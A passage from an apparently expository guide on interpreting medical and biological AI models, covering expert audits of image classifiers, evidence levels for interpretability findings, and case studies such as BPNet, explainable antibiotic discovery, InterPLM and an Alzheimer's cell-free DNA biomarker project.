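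Some tasks served as positive controls, meaning tests with a known answer. Doctors can see a cataract in a photograph, and the method found the spokes that some cataracts form in the lens. For abnormal X-rays, it found an enlarged heart. If it had missed these signs, there would have been little reason to believe its more surprising results.

In the first stage, Lang and colleagues wanted each classifier to reach an AUROC of about 0.8 or more, to make sure it had learned something relevant, but they didn't apply this threshold strictly. Four of the eight classifiers fell below 0.8, and the ones for blood sugar and smoking reached only 0.70 and 0.71. A weak classifier can still use a real sign of disease, but there is less reason to expect it to.

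*Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI* (Bennett, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) describes a nine-member panel that included AI researchers, clinicians, a specialist in how people use medical devices, and two social scientists who knew epidemiology. For each attribute, the clinicians and AI researchers first agreed on a plain description, such as "eyelid margins become paler", and suggested a medical reason. The social scientists then looked for other explanations, such as how staff had taken the images or which patients had access to the clinic. The whole panel then discussed the evidence and put the finding into one of four categories.

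| Category | Example | The panel's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Known association | Less visible blood vessels on the white of the eye go with low haemoglobin | This is a familiar sign of anaemia |
| Known association that may need more statistical work | Wider veins in the retina go with smoking | Heart disease and diabetes could account for the link |
| Novel association to investigate | A paler eyelid margin goes with high blood sugar | Diseased glands in the eyelid are one possible cause |
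| Probable confounding or other bias | Thicker eyeliner goes with low haemoglobin, and lower collarbones go with Black race | The patient's sex or the type of X-ray could account for the link |

The AI researchers first described the eyeliner attribute as "eye makeup". A clinician pointed out that women wear more makeup and tend to have lower haemoglobin than men, so the classifier might be using eyeliner as a sign of sex. Consistent with this, adding eyeliner also raised the predicted chance that the patient was female. The panel noticed that the eyeliner was specifically black, and the social scientists asked whether the pattern would hold for darker skin or lighter eyeliner. They also suggested analysing women and men separately. If the link between eyeliner and haemoglobin then disappeared, sex would probably explain it.

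The collarbone finding shows why general knowledge isn't enough. Collarbones tend to appear higher in the front-to-back X-rays that staff take with portable machines at a patient's bedside. Black patients in the United States are hospitalised more often, so the panel expected them to have more bedside X-rays and therefore higher collarbones. The classifier had instead learned to associate higher collarbones with White patients. This may be because 75.9% of White patients' X-rays in the dataset were front-to-back, compared with 68.9% of Black patients' X-rays. The panel had the right kind of explanation, but it needed a count of the dataset to see why the direction was wrong.

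Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in a summary of the original paper, list the pale eyelid margin as a possible novel signal. The panel suggested that it reflects disease of the oil glands in the eyelid, which is more common in people with diabetes, but also listed medications, irritants and makeup as possible causes. The finding comes from the classifier with an AUROC of 0.70. Every patient in the dataset had diabetes, so gland disease could explain the finding only if it were worse in patients with higher blood sugar. Lang and colleagues say that it is, but that the mechanism isn't well understood.

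The categories lead to different next steps. A novel association may deserve a new study, while a confounded one may mean retraining the classifier on different data. But the categories reflect the panel's opinion, and Lang and colleagues stress that their method can't establish causes. Bennett and colleagues add that a panel shares its members' biases, and that they should have deliberately recruited panelists who had experienced racism in healthcare.

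### Whether the images look real

Experts can't judge a generated image properly if its flaws distract them. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) measured how often experts could spot generated images. Their generator adds signs of diabetic eye disease, such as small bleeds, to a photograph of a healthy retina, or removes them from a diseased one. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw three images at a time, for up to 20 seconds, and had to pick the generated one, which they would do 33% of the time by guessing.

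With an older technique, the ophthalmologists picked out the generated image 90.4% of the time and the AI researchers 80.6%. With the new one, participants overall were right only 36.3% of the time, and the two professions did about equally badly.

The professions differed more on cross-sectional scans, which show the layers of the retina. Ophthalmologists beat chance for all four classes of scan and picked out 66.7% of the generated scans that were meant to look healthy. AI researchers did significantly worse overall. When the generator turned a diseased scan into a healthy one, it tended to fill in the cavities but didn't restore the normal thickness of the layers. An AI researcher who screens such images alone may therefore approve scans with the wrong anatomy.

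Ilanchezian and colleagues also asked five ophthalmologists to decide whether 40 retinas had diabetic disease serious enough for a referral. The ophthalmologists were right for 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the generated ones, which suggests that the added or removed signs made medical sense. The test was favourable because the researchers had chosen generated images that more than five participants in the first test had mistaken for real ones. Three of the paper's authors were also participants.

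A realistic image may still explain the classifier poorly. When only the more accurate classifier guided the generator, the changes were often hard to see. Ilanchezian and colleagues therefore combined it with a second classifier, trained to resist tiny misleading changes, and the resulting images showed clear lesions. These images changed the accurate classifier's prediction, but some of their details may come from the second classifier or the generator. This matters little for showing patients what poor blood sugar control might do to their eyes, one use the researchers propose. For an audit, a team should also plant a known clue, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the red dot.

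### A protocol for reading

These studies, together with the general problem of hindsight, suggest a protocol. Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence.

1. A program draws the examples at random and mixes in decoys.
2. At least two experts describe the examples separately, without knowing which model or prediction they belong to.
3. The experts write down which way they expect each attribute to move the prediction, and why.
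4. Someone else uses the descriptions to predict the model's output on new examples.
5. The team reveals the directions, discusses possible causes and assigns categories.

The number of examples experts need to see depends on how rare an attribute is. If an attribute affects 10% of images, five random examples will miss it 59% of the time, whereas 30 will miss it about 4% of the time. Lang and colleagues showed their panel five animations at a time, which is enough to describe an attribute that a program has already isolated but not to learn how common it is. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) criticises developers of COVID-19 detectors who published only one to three saliency maps as part of their evaluation. For a sparse autoencoder feature, the sample should also include examples that activate it weakly or not at all. The strongest examples may all be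 zinc-binding proteins even if the feature also responds to many other proteins.

Random selection matters because people tend to choose clear and sensible examples. Google's panel had time for only 15 of the 42 attributes, so one expert in each field chose which to review, partly by whether the change looked physiologically plausible. This is understandable, but it favours findings that already make sense and may exclude both the model's shortcuts and new discoveries. An expert could instead remove duplicates and broken images, then let a program choose at random from the rest.

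Decoys show how readily experts find meaning where there is none. They could be image pairs made for a classifier trained on shuffled labels, or features from an untrained copy of the model. If an expert names a pattern for 24 of 30 real features (80%) and 7 of 10 decoys (70%), being able to name a feature is very weak evidence that it means anything. The team can also show a few real examples twice to check whether the expert gives the same answer both times.

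When measuring agreement between experts, a simple percentage can mislead. If two people each tick "hair" at random for 5% of the pairs, they will agree on about 90% of them, almost always because neither ticked it. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two dermatologists agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A low kappa may mean that the experts are seeing different things or using different words for the same thing, such as "inflamed" and "pinker". The experts can then define the terms and try again on new pairs.

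The fourth step is to test the description. For example, a second dermatologist could read "pinker skin raises the score" and then predict which image in each of 20 new pairs the model scored higher. Someone guessing at random would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time. A good result supports a claim about the model, but a claim about the body would still need an experiment.

The form should also allow "I see no difference" and "I see a difference but don't know what it is". Lang and colleagues found some attributes that experts could see in the animations but couldn't clearly describe or explain. If the form requires a name, an expert will probably supply one. The team should report how many attributes experts couldn't identify, especially those with a large effect on the prediction.

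### The pull of the familiar

Experts tend to look for explanations they already know. In the Google study, one attribute was a thicker corneal arcus, a pale ring at the edge of the cornea that is common in older people. The thicker ring went with lower blood sugar. Before the clinicians knew which way it moved the prediction, they expected it to go with higher blood sugar, because older patients have had more time for their diabetes to get worse.

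Researchers who knew the dataset helped the panel find a better explanation. The photographs came from a screening programme that refers patients with serious eye disease elsewhere, so the older patients who remained tended to be healthier. The team's plots of blood sugar and eye disease against age supported this. If the clinicians had known the direction from the start, they might have immediately offered an explanation that fitted it, and nobody would have seen how easily they could also explain the opposite.

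In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist who worked on the skin audit, similarly suggests that a classifier might associate hair with melanoma because its training data happened to include many melanomas on hairy skin. This could be true of some classifiers on clinical photographs, but in dermoscopic images hair usually went with benign predictions. The same explanation would fit that result if the training data included many harmless moles on hairy skin. Testing the explanation requires counting the hairy images in the training data.

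Experts can also miss patterns a model uses if those patterns are unfamiliar to them. DeGrave's thesis discusses models that predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists find difficult. Such models may rely partly on patterns that people struggle to recognise. The dermatology audit could count only the differences that dermatologists noticed, so it might have missed subtle changes that had a large effect on the score.

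An AI researcher can sometimes estimate how much the experts' description leaves out. Suppose a classifier scores the malignant version of an image 0.30 higher than the benign version, and the only difference the experts name is a pink tint. If correcting the tint reduces the gap to 0.25, the experts have probably missed most of what the classifier responds to.

### Labels written by language models

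Sparse autoencoders produce far more features than experts can read. Kendiukhov extracted 82,525 from the cell model Geneformer, and a biologist who spent ten minutes on each would need about seven years of full-time work to describe them all. A language model can write the descriptions instead. The usual method is to give it the examples that activate a feature most strongly, often with their database entries, and ask what they have in common.

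A language model can label features quickly and knows terms from many specialities. But like the experts, it can produce a plausible label for almost any group of genes or proteins, because it has learned from a huge amount of biology writing. For example, suppose 12 of the 20 proteins that most activate a feature are kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules, and the language model labels the feature "kinase activity". The feature might instead respond to a short stretch rich in the amino acid glycine, which many kinases contain. A biologist who saw the 20 sequences might notice this, but someone who read only the finished labels would have no reason to doubt this one.

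To test the label, the team can collect kinases without the glycine-rich stretch and other proteins with it, and see which of them activate the feature. A person or a second language model can also be given only the label and asked to predict which new examples will activate the feature. These examples should include near misses like the ones above, because telling a kinase from an unrelated protein is too easy. The team can also have the first language model label features from an untrained network. If it labels them as confidently as features from the trained network, its confidence is weak evidence that a label is correct.

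It also helps to ask separately what the examples have in common, what that might mean, and which examples don't fit. This separates observations that are easy to check, such as "12 of 20 are kinases", from guesses about biology, such as "regulates cell growth". The language model should be allowed to answer "unknown", and the team should check that it sometimes does.

Another automatic method compares a feature's genes with groups in standard databases, so it finds only what biologists have already catalogued. The half of Kendiukhov's features that matched no known group could be noise, unknown biology or a mixture. Chance matches are also common. A team that tests a meaningless feature against 1,000 groups and accepts any p-value below 0.05 should expect about 50 matches, so it has to correct for the number of tests.

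Biologists can check a random sample of the feature labels. If they accept 88 out of 100, the true share of acceptable labels is probably between 80% and 93%. That may be good enough for searching a large collection of features, but not for choosing a single gene to study, so a biologist should read the examples behind any label before the laboratory spends months on it.

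## Testing a finding outside the model

A description of a feature is only a claim about the model, even if a second expert can use it to predict the model's output. To establish a finding about biology, a team has to test the description against data not used in training, and then usually in a cell or an animal. Few results have reached this stage. Two that have come from work on a DNA model called BPNet and from a search for new antibiotics. In both cases, the same people could examine the model and run the experiments.

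### Six levels of evidence

One useful scale has six levels. The examples for the first four are illustrative.

| Level | What the team has shown | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone can decode the information from the model | A probe reads a cell's type from a cell model's internal values | The same probe on an untrained copy of the model and on the raw data |
| 2 | An internal feature has a coherent biological meaning | A feature is active for genes that build ribosomes | Random groups of genes that are equally active and equally well studied |
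| 3 | The feature adds information beyond simple measures and known confounders | A feature improves the prediction of who responds to a drug | A simple model with age, disease stage and hospital, scored on the same held-out patients |
| 4 | Changing the feature changes the model's computation | Switching off a cell-division feature lowers the predicted activity of cell-division genes | Switching off other features that are equally active |
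| 5 | The result holds in other data, models or species, or works as a separate tool | Biologists use DNA patterns from BPNet without running the network | Data from another laboratory, with nothing refitted |
| 6 | The result predicts an unknown fact, and a later experiment confirms it | A change to two letters of DNA alters protein binding as predicted | A prediction written down in advance and an unaltered comparison |

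A level 2 result can look better than it is. Suppose a feature is most active for 20 genes, and the team labels it "protein synthesis" because ten of them help to build ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins. Ribosomal genes are among the most active in almost every cell, so a feature that only tracks how active a gene is could produce the same list. To check, the team can draw 1,000 random sets of 20 genes with activity similar to that of the original 20. If 400 of these sets match the label as well as the feature does, the match is no evidence for the label.

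Many results fail at level 3. Suppose a team uses a model's internal values to predict whether one gene controls another, and the predictions reach an AUROC of 0.72 against a reference list. If a score based only on how active each gene is reaches 0.71, and combining the two still gives 0.72, the internal values add almost nothing. Simple gene-level scores like this one accounted for most of what researchers had interpreted as gene networks in attention maps.

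Level 4 tests the model, and a feature can pass it while failing level 3. For example, a model may really use a feature that represents the hospital's scanner. The test can also mislead in either direction. Switching off a useful feature may change little if other features carry the same information, and setting a feature to zero may produce internal values that no real cell would produce. A team can guard against these unrealistic values by copying in values from a real cell of another type instead.

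At level 5, the main question is how much the team had to refit. If a method needs a new layer trained on every new dataset, that layer may be responsible for the results. The clearest case is a finding that a biologist can state and measure without the original model, which Goodfire and Prima Mente attempted to produce for Alzheimer's disease.

Level 6 requires an experiment that the team planned before knowing the result. An existing paper that supports a feature is weaker evidence, because someone who searches the literature for 100 features will find support for several of them by chance.

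A team need not work through every level in order. Levels 1, 2 and 4 concern the model, while levels 3 and 5 concern patterns in data. Only level 6 can support a claim about the body, and only if the experiment changes something rather than just observing it. A team that wants to audit a model may need level 4 and nothing above it. A team looking for a drug target can skip level 4, since the target's value to patients doesn't depend on whether the network used the feature.

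### Pitfalls on the way up

In their 2024 review of computational biology, Chen and colleagues describe three common mistakes, one of which is relying on a single interpretability method. Methods make different assumptions, so they often rank the inputs of the same model differently. In one assessment the review cites, different methods picked different top genes for telling tissues apart. Some attribution methods compare the real input with a neutral reference, such as a DNA sequence encoded as all zeros, so even the same method can give different scores if the reference changes.

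The remedy is to run several methods with several settings. The developers of Enformer, which predicts gene activity from DNA, used three kinds of score. If the methods disagree, the team can test them on a case where biologists already know the answer, such as a protein whose preferred DNA pattern is well established. Chen and colleagues found no method that performs best on every benchmark, so a team can't resolve a disagreement by picking the most respected tool. Agreement between methods is only mildly reassuring, because they can share a flaw and they all describe the same model, including its mistakes.

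Faithfulness is whether an explanation matches what the model does, and stability is whether similar inputs or repeated runs give similar explanations. Stability is easier to measure. The developers of C.Origami, which predicts how DNA folds, reran one explanation method with different random seeds and window sizes and found it less robust than two alternatives. If the top 20 genes change with every seed, a laboratory has no reason to order materials for any of them. An explanation can also be stable but wrong, for example if every run finds the same shortcut.

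Another mistake is to stop at the raw output. An attribution method for DNA scores every letter, which may mean a million scores for a thousand short sequences. A biologist can't do much with these until someone has grouped the high-scoring stretches into recurring patterns. For genes, the usual step is an enrichment test, which checks whether the top genes share a known function more often than chance would predict. This processing involves choices. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has many attention heads that weigh parts of the input against one another, and each may track something different. Some researchers average all the heads, some average within a layer, and others examine heads one by one. The team should report which approach it used and whether the finding holds under the alternatives.

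The last mistake is showing only the best examples. A paper may display three stretches of DNA where the high scores fall exactly on a known pattern and leave out thousands where they don't. Chen and colleagues think this usually happens without intent to mislead, because researchers tend to pick their clearest examples for a figure. They recommend measuring agreement with existing knowledge across the entire dataset and reporting high scores that don't fit. Developers of one breast-lesion classifier, for instance, calculated how well the regions it relied on matched regions that experts had marked.

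These habits seem to persist. According to the newsletter *BioAI Weekly*, one paper argues that most genomic studies still apply a single method and validate its findings anecdotally. Agreement with existing knowledge can't be the only test either, because a method that finds only known patterns is of no use for discovery. At some point, therefore, the team has to do an experiment.

### BPNet: from a network to an edited genome

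Cells switch genes on and off partly through transcription factors, proteins that bind to DNA. Each recognises a motif, a short pattern of DNA letters. Biologists knew many motifs but knew much less about how their arrangement affects binding, for example whether one protein binds better if another's motif is 20 letters away. In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) set out to extract such rules from a neural network.

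The Stowers Institute's *Explainable AI for decoding genome biology* (2021) describes the Kansas City institute's collaboration with Stanford University and the Technical University of Munich. Julia Zeitlinger's laboratory at Stowers produced the binding data and ran the later experiments. Žiga Avsec, from Julien Gagneur's group in Munich, was the paper's lead author. Anshul Kundaje's group at Stanford had already developed the attribution tool DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco, a program that groups high-scoring stretches of DNA into motifs. The groups also met in person, and an account by Fryman for Stowers includes a photograph of Kundaje with five Stowers members of the project during a visit in 2019.

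The Stowers group measured where four transcription factors (Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4) bind in mouse embryonic stem cells. Their method, ChIP-nexus, uses an enzyme to trim the DNA around each bound protein, which locates the protein to within a single letter of DNA. This gave 147,974 regions of 1,000 letters each. BPNet learned to predict the binding profile of all four proteins from the DNA sequence alone.

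On chromosomes held back from training, BPNet predicted the positions of strong binding about as well as a repeat experiment did. It was worse at predicting the total amount of binding in a region, with a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.94 between repeated experiments. Avsec and colleagues had expected this, because the total also depends on how tightly the cell has packed its DNA, so they concentrated on the shape of the binding profile.

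#### Reading the rules

DeepLIFT scored how much each DNA letter contributed to the predictions, and TF-MoDISco grouped the high-scoring stretches into 51 motifs. Eighteen were suspiciously long, and most of these came from retrotransposons, pieces of DNA that have copied themselves around the genome. The copies keep the same motifs at the same distances, so a researcher who only counted common spacings would mistake shared ancestry for a rule about binding. One family of retrotransposons accounted for 83% of the most frequent 1% of spacings between motifs. The team chose 11 representative motifs from the 33 shorter ones and mapped 241,005 instances of them.

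The team then used BPNet for simulated experiments. They placed one motif in the middle of 128 random DNA sequences and recorded the height of the predicted binding peak. They added another motif at a set distance, measured the peak again, and repeated this for distances up to 160 letters. The effect of motif B on binding at motif A is

effect = (h_AB − (h_B − h_0)) / h_A

where h_AB is the height with both motifs present, h_A and h_B are the heights with only one, and h_0 is the height with neither. All four heights come from the same place, the peak at motif A. Suppose that h_A is 100, h_AB is 170, h_B is 20 and h_0 is 10. Motif B alone adds 10 at that position, so the effect is 160/100, or 1.6. Motif B has raised binding at motif A by 60%.

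A nearby Sox2 motif increased the predicted binding of Nanog, but a Nanog motif did not increase the binding of Sox2. Nanog also bound best when its partner motifs were at multiples of about 10.5 letters. The DNA helix makes a full turn about every 10.5 letters, so motifs with this spacing lie on the same side of it. Zeitlinger told Scientific Computing World that the finding was surprising "because we did not specifically search for this pattern".

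The pattern appeared in five models trained on different parts of the data and in a model trained on ChIP-seq, an older and less precise kind of binding data, so it was unlikely to be a quirk of one network. The original measurements also showed stronger Nanog binding at the preferred distances. A one-layer version of BPNet did not detect the pattern, and neither did the standard motif-finding programs.

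#### Editing the genome

To test the rules in living cells, the Stowers team chose one region on mouse chromosome 10 with both a Sox2 and a Nanog motif. They used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change the core of one motif or the other. In the Sox2 motif, for example, they changed TTG to AGG. They grew three separate cell lines for each edit and measured binding again.

| Edited motif | Effect on Sox2 binding | Effect on Nanog binding |
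|---|---|---|
| Sox2 | Lost at the motif | Almost lost near the edit and reduced at the Nanog motif |
| Nanog | No noticeable change | Lost at the motif and reduced nearby |

BPNet had predicted all four results. The one-way influence of Sox2 on Nanog therefore reaches level 6 at this site, because changing the DNA in a cell changed the binding. The network also pointed to motifs for two proteins the team had not measured, Zic3 and Esrrb. New binding experiments found a strong signal for Zic3 at its predicted sites and a more diffuse one for Esrrb.

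The evidence for the 10.5-letter rule is weaker. The edits destroyed motifs but did not move them, so they showed that neighbouring Nanog sites strengthen each other's binding but did not test the spacing directly. A more direct experiment would insert five letters between two motifs, which turns one of them to the opposite side of the helix, or ten instead, which brings it back. If the rule is right, binding should fall with five letters and mostly recover with ten. The team also edited only one region, chosen because it showed the pattern clearly, and measured binding but not gene activity.

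Avsec and colleagues avoided most of the pitfalls. They accounted for all 51 motifs, including the awkward ones. They chose the DeepLIFT reference sequence that gave scores closest to those from mutating letters one at a time. They also compared BPNet with MEME and HOMER, two established programs that look for patterns more common in bound DNA than elsewhere. On held-out chromosomes, BPNet's motif sites had a clear binding peak in the experimental data more often than the other programs' sites did, especially for Nanog.

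Other researchers have since reused the approach. *JASPAR 2026*, the latest version of a public database of binding motifs, includes motifs for 240 human transcription factors that its curators extracted from BPNet models. Biologists can look these up without running a neural network, so the motifs are a standalone tool in the sense of level 5. *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* applies BPNet to five other proteins in mouse trophoblast stem cells, which give rise to the placenta. This shows that the method works in another cell type, but not that the Nanog rule holds there.

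### A new class of antibiotics

Wong and colleagues' *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2023) used explanations to choose which chemicals to buy, whereas in the BPNet project the explanation was the main result. The team wanted drugs against *Staphylococcus aureus*, including MRSA, the strains that resist common antibiotics. Felix Wong and Erica Zheng led the work in James Collins's laboratory at MIT and the Broad Institute. Collins's group ran the first screen, built the models and organised the follow-up tests, so the project had less trouble communicating across fields than most.

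To gather training data, researchers tested 39,312 compounds on *S. aureus* in the laboratory and found that 512 of them, or 1.3%, stopped most of the growth. They also tested the compounds on three types of human cell, because a compound that kills bacteria may also harm human cells. They then trained graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, to predict antibiotic activity and toxicity.

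The networks scored 12,076,365 compounds. For those with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity, the team looked for a rationale, a part of the molecule that got a high activity score on its own. A search algorithm removed atoms and bonds piece by piece, scored what remained, and kept the small fragments that still scored well. Compounds with the same rationale formed a candidate class.

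This is more useful to a chemist than a list of high scores. If ten compounds share a fragment, a chemist can keep it and vary the rest to make the drug safer or easier to absorb. The team can also discard classes that resemble existing antibiotics, to which bacteria may already be resistant.

The team obtained and tested 283 compounds. Those that worked against *S. aureus* were disproportionately common in the classes based on rationales. Two compounds from one class looked especially promising, and the numbers narrowed like this:

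| Stage | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Tested in the laboratory to train the models | 39,312 |
| Active against *S. aureus* in that first screen | 512 |
| Scored by the models | 12,076,365 |
| Obtained and tested | 283 |
| Most promising, from the same new class | 2 |

The class worked against MRSA and enterococci resistant to vancomycin, an antibiotic that doctors often hold in reserve. In mice with MRSA infections of the skin or thigh, treatment cut the number of bacteria roughly tenfold. *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (2023), a short briefing on the study in *Nature*, also describes the class's activity in laboratory dishes and in animals. The prediction that this class would kill the bacteria therefore reaches level 6. These results don't show that it can treat people, since many compounds that work in mice fail in patients.

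The rationale explained the score but not how the compounds kill bacteria. A fragment that predicts activity is a good guide to which molecules to try next, but the team needed separate experiments to study the mechanism. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong said they had "pretty strong evidence" that the compounds disrupt the proton motive force, a difference in charge and acidity across the bacterial membrane that the cell uses to make energy.

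The contribution of the explanations is hard to judge. If the 283 compounds had been a random sample with the same 1.3% success rate as the first screen, about four would have worked. A higher number would show that the scores were useful, but a black-box model could have provided them. The enrichment among rationale-based classes is better evidence that the explanations themselves were useful. The obvious alternative is to group the highest-scoring compounds by shared structure with ordinary chemistry software, which requires no interpretation of the network. A laboratory choosing between the two methods would want to know how many compounds from each list worked.

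### InterPLM and the gaps in protein databases

Many interpretability projects in biology stop well before an experiment. In *InterPLM* (2024), Elana Simon and James Zou of Stanford trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a model that learns to fill in missing amino acids in proteins. Up to 2,548 features per layer closely matched known concepts, such as binding sites, together covering up to 143 concepts. At most 46 of the model's individual neurons per layer matched known concepts, and they covered 15.

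Simon and Zou ran a control that much similar work lacks. When they shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained autoencoders on the result, they still got features for individual amino acids but none for complex concepts such as binding sites. So the complex features came from what ESM-2 had learned, and not just from the autoencoder or the letters in the sequence, which makes this solid level 2 evidence.

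Some features pointed to possible gaps in Swiss-Prot, a protein database that experts curate by hand. One feature responded to the Nudix box, a stretch of amino acids typical of a family of enzymes that break down certain phosphate compounds. It was also strongly active on a protein that Swiss-Prot did not label as having a Nudix box. Another database, InterPro, listed the Nudix box for that protein, so Swiss-Prot was probably missing the label.

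This insight is usable because a curator can add the label. But it falls short of level 6, since the confirmation came from an existing record, not from a test of the protein. It doesn't clearly reach level 3 either. InterPro relies largely on established methods that compare sequences with known families, so an older and cheaper tool had already found the motif. Features that mark a site no existing tool recognises would be more interesting. A laboratory could then produce the protein, change the amino acids that the feature marks, and see whether the protein stops working.

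Simon and Zou also altered features directly, which is a level 4 test. Some features respond to the amino acid glycine when it repeats at regular intervals, as it does in collagen. Increasing such a feature at one position made ESM-2 predict glycine more strongly at other positions in the pattern. The model evidently uses these features, but biologists have known about the pattern in collagen for decades.

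A protein project can easily pass levels 2 and 4 this way without revealing any new biology. Before a laboratory studies an unlabelled feature, experts should check whether it reflects only a gap in one database, as the Nudix box feature did.

### Is it worth the cost?

Findings from interpretability compete with findings from ordinary statistics for the same laboratory time. To find genes involved in a disease, for example, a biologist can run a differential expression analysis, which compares each gene's average activity in patients and healthy people. This takes an afternoon, and other biologists know how to judge the result. Using a foundation model and a sparse autoencoder may take months. The extra work is justified only if it leads to better candidates or to kinds the simpler analysis can't find.

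MEME and HOMER look for patterns that are more common than expected. Letters around the Nanog motif helped BPNet predict binding when they were present, even though they were no more common than usual. Avsec told Scientific Computing World that a classic model relies on rigid, hand-written rules so that people can interpret it. Such a model can find only the kinds of pattern its designers allowed for.

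The case is weaker for models of gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov found that Geneformer's features reveal very little about which genes control which. A researcher choosing genes for an experiment on regulation would probably do better to start from the results of experiments that switch genes off. Better interpretability tools can't recover what a model never learned, but training on such experiments may produce models that have learned more about regulation.

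No study seems to have measured directly whether interpretability gives more confirmed hypotheses per experiment. As a rough example, suppose an experiment costs $5,000, and 20% of candidates from an ordinary regression hold up, compared with 30% from interpretability. Each confirmed finding then costs $25,000 in experiments with the regression and about $16,700 with interpretability. If the interpretability work adds $40,000 in salaries and computing, it breaks even at 16 experiments. For a laboratory that can afford only five, the regression would cost less per confirmed finding.

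These success rates are invented, and a team rarely knows its own in advance. It can estimate them by mixing the top candidates from each method and having the laboratory test them without knowing which method suggested each one. Small trials are easy to overinterpret. If tests confirm 8 of 20 interpretability candidates and 4 of 20 from the regression, a gap at least that large would occur about 30% of the time even if the two lists were equally good. To reliably detect a true difference between 40% and 20%, the laboratory would need to test about 80 candidates from each list. Few laboratories can test that many for one project, but several groups could pool their results if they all recorded which method suggested each candidate.

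Testing can also become the bottleneck. If AI speeds up the early stages of research but experiments take as long as before, untested hypotheses pile up. An autoencoder that produces thousands of features could add to this backlog.

A biologist with a backlog needs help choosing which hypotheses to test more than they need new ones. Interpretability can provide some of that help. The BPNet team simulated experiments on every pair of the four main motifs at distances of up to 160 letters, which would have been impossible with CRISPR, and used the results to pick one region to edit. The antibiotic team used rationales to narrow 12 million compounds to a few hundred. An AI researcher can do the same on a smaller scale by giving the laboratory five candidates instead of 50, each with its level of evidence, the simple baseline it beat, and the experimental result that would prove it wrong.

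## A worked example: DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (28 January 2026) describes an attempt by the interpretability company and its partner Prima Mente to narrow down candidates in this way. Prima Mente had a model that could detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample, but nobody knew which of the many signals in the blood the model used. The partners found that it relied mostly on the lengths of DNA fragments, which they had not expected, and then built a much simpler test from those lengths. They tried this test on only 25 people, so the finding is still a hypothesis.

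### DNA fragments in the blood

Dying cells release DNA, which enzymes cut into short pieces. Biologists call the pieces that circulate in the blood cell-free DNA. Most of it normally comes from white blood cells, but damaged tissues also contribute (Macías, Alba-Linares and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease*). Cell-free DNA has a half-life of only 15 to 30 minutes (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*), so a blood sample mostly reflects very recent cell death.

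Each fragment carries information besides its sequence of letters, including methylation, the small chemical tags (methyl groups) that cells attach to some of the Cs in their DNA. These tags help control which genes are active, and their pattern differs between cell types, so it can suggest whether a fragment came from, say, a neuron or an immune cell. The review *Considering Biomarkers of Neurodegeneration in Alzheimer’s Disease* favours methylation for clinical use for this reason and because the tags are stable in the blood.

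Another kind is the fragment's length. Inside a cell, DNA winds around spools of protein. About 147 letters wrap around each spool and roughly 20 more sit next to it as a linker, as *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* explains. The spool shields its DNA from the enzymes, so the most common length in blood plasma is about 167 letters. Shorter fragments could mean that the DNA was packed differently, the cell died differently, or other enzymes cut it. Cancer researchers already use fragment length because DNA fragments from tumours tend to be shorter.

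### What each partner brought

Prima Mente brought the data, the model and a laboratory. The company trained its Pleiades model, which has 7 billion weights, on 1.9 trillion tokens, each a DNA letter or a methyl tag. To detect Alzheimer's disease, it used blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a clinical diagnosis. The patients and controls were well matched for age and sex. The samples yielded more than 30 billion DNA fragments, and the company kept those from regions where methylation differs between cell types relevant to the disease. A classifier on top of Pleiades combines the fragments within each region, then combines the regions into one prediction per person.

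Goodfire brought interpretability methods and scientists who knew how to use them. According to its customer story *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, the scientists joined Prima Mente's team once the model had finished training, and Prima Mente wanted to decide how to spend its laboratory hours when the model might be using any of thousands of signals. So from the start, the project had someone to use the findings and an action for them to guide, unlike the suicide-risk project at GGzE.

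### From probes to fragment length

Goodfire first trained probes on the values in Pleiades' last layer, which feed the disease classifier. The probes predicted a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but its position in the genome less well. This is only level 1 evidence. Probes on even an untrained copy of Pleiades might predict length, because a fragment's length is roughly the number of letters the model receives. Goodfire doesn't report results for an untrained copy.

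To find out what the classifier used, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer, using cell-free DNA from Pleiades' original training data. They then used gradient attribution, which estimates how much the prediction would change if a feature became slightly more active. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

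Liu and colleagues note that fragments with less methylation are generally shorter, so a feature that correlates with length could partly track methylation. The team could test this by removing a fragment's methyl tags without changing its length, trimming the fragment without changing its share of tagged letters, and comparing how much each change affects the feature. Goodfire also reports switching off the main signals to look for subtler ones, but the customer story gives no numbers.

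Next, the researchers reduced Pleiades' internal values to three dimensions and plotted them. The fragments lay along a U-shaped curve in order of length, and its curvature changed near 147 and 167 letters. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the model represents these lengths especially precisely. The evidence is hard to judge, because one passage says the curve bends least near 167 letters and another says it bends most there. Pleiades may also treat 167 differently just because it is the most common length in the training data.

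### A simple test without Pleiades

If length really drives the predictions, a model that knows only about length should also detect the disease. The team calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of fragments shorter than the 147-letter core, in each of 354 regions:

7 measures × 354 regions = 2,478 candidates

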